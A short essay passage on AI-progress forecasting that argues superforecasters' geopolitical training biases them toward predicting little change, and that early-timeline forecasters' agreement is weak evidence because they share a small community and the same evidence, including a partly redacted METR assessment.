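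Superforecasters have less at stake, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) shows that most of them qualified through geopolitical tournaments. Predicting little change is often right in geopolitics, and that habit would produce the errors they made about mathematics.

The forecasters who give the earliest dates mostly know one another and read the same evidence. Mother Jones describes a small world of nonprofits where many of the premises remain contested. Several people in this world changed their forecasts in November because of a single METR assessment, from which Anthropic had redacted the most important data. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each had used separate data.
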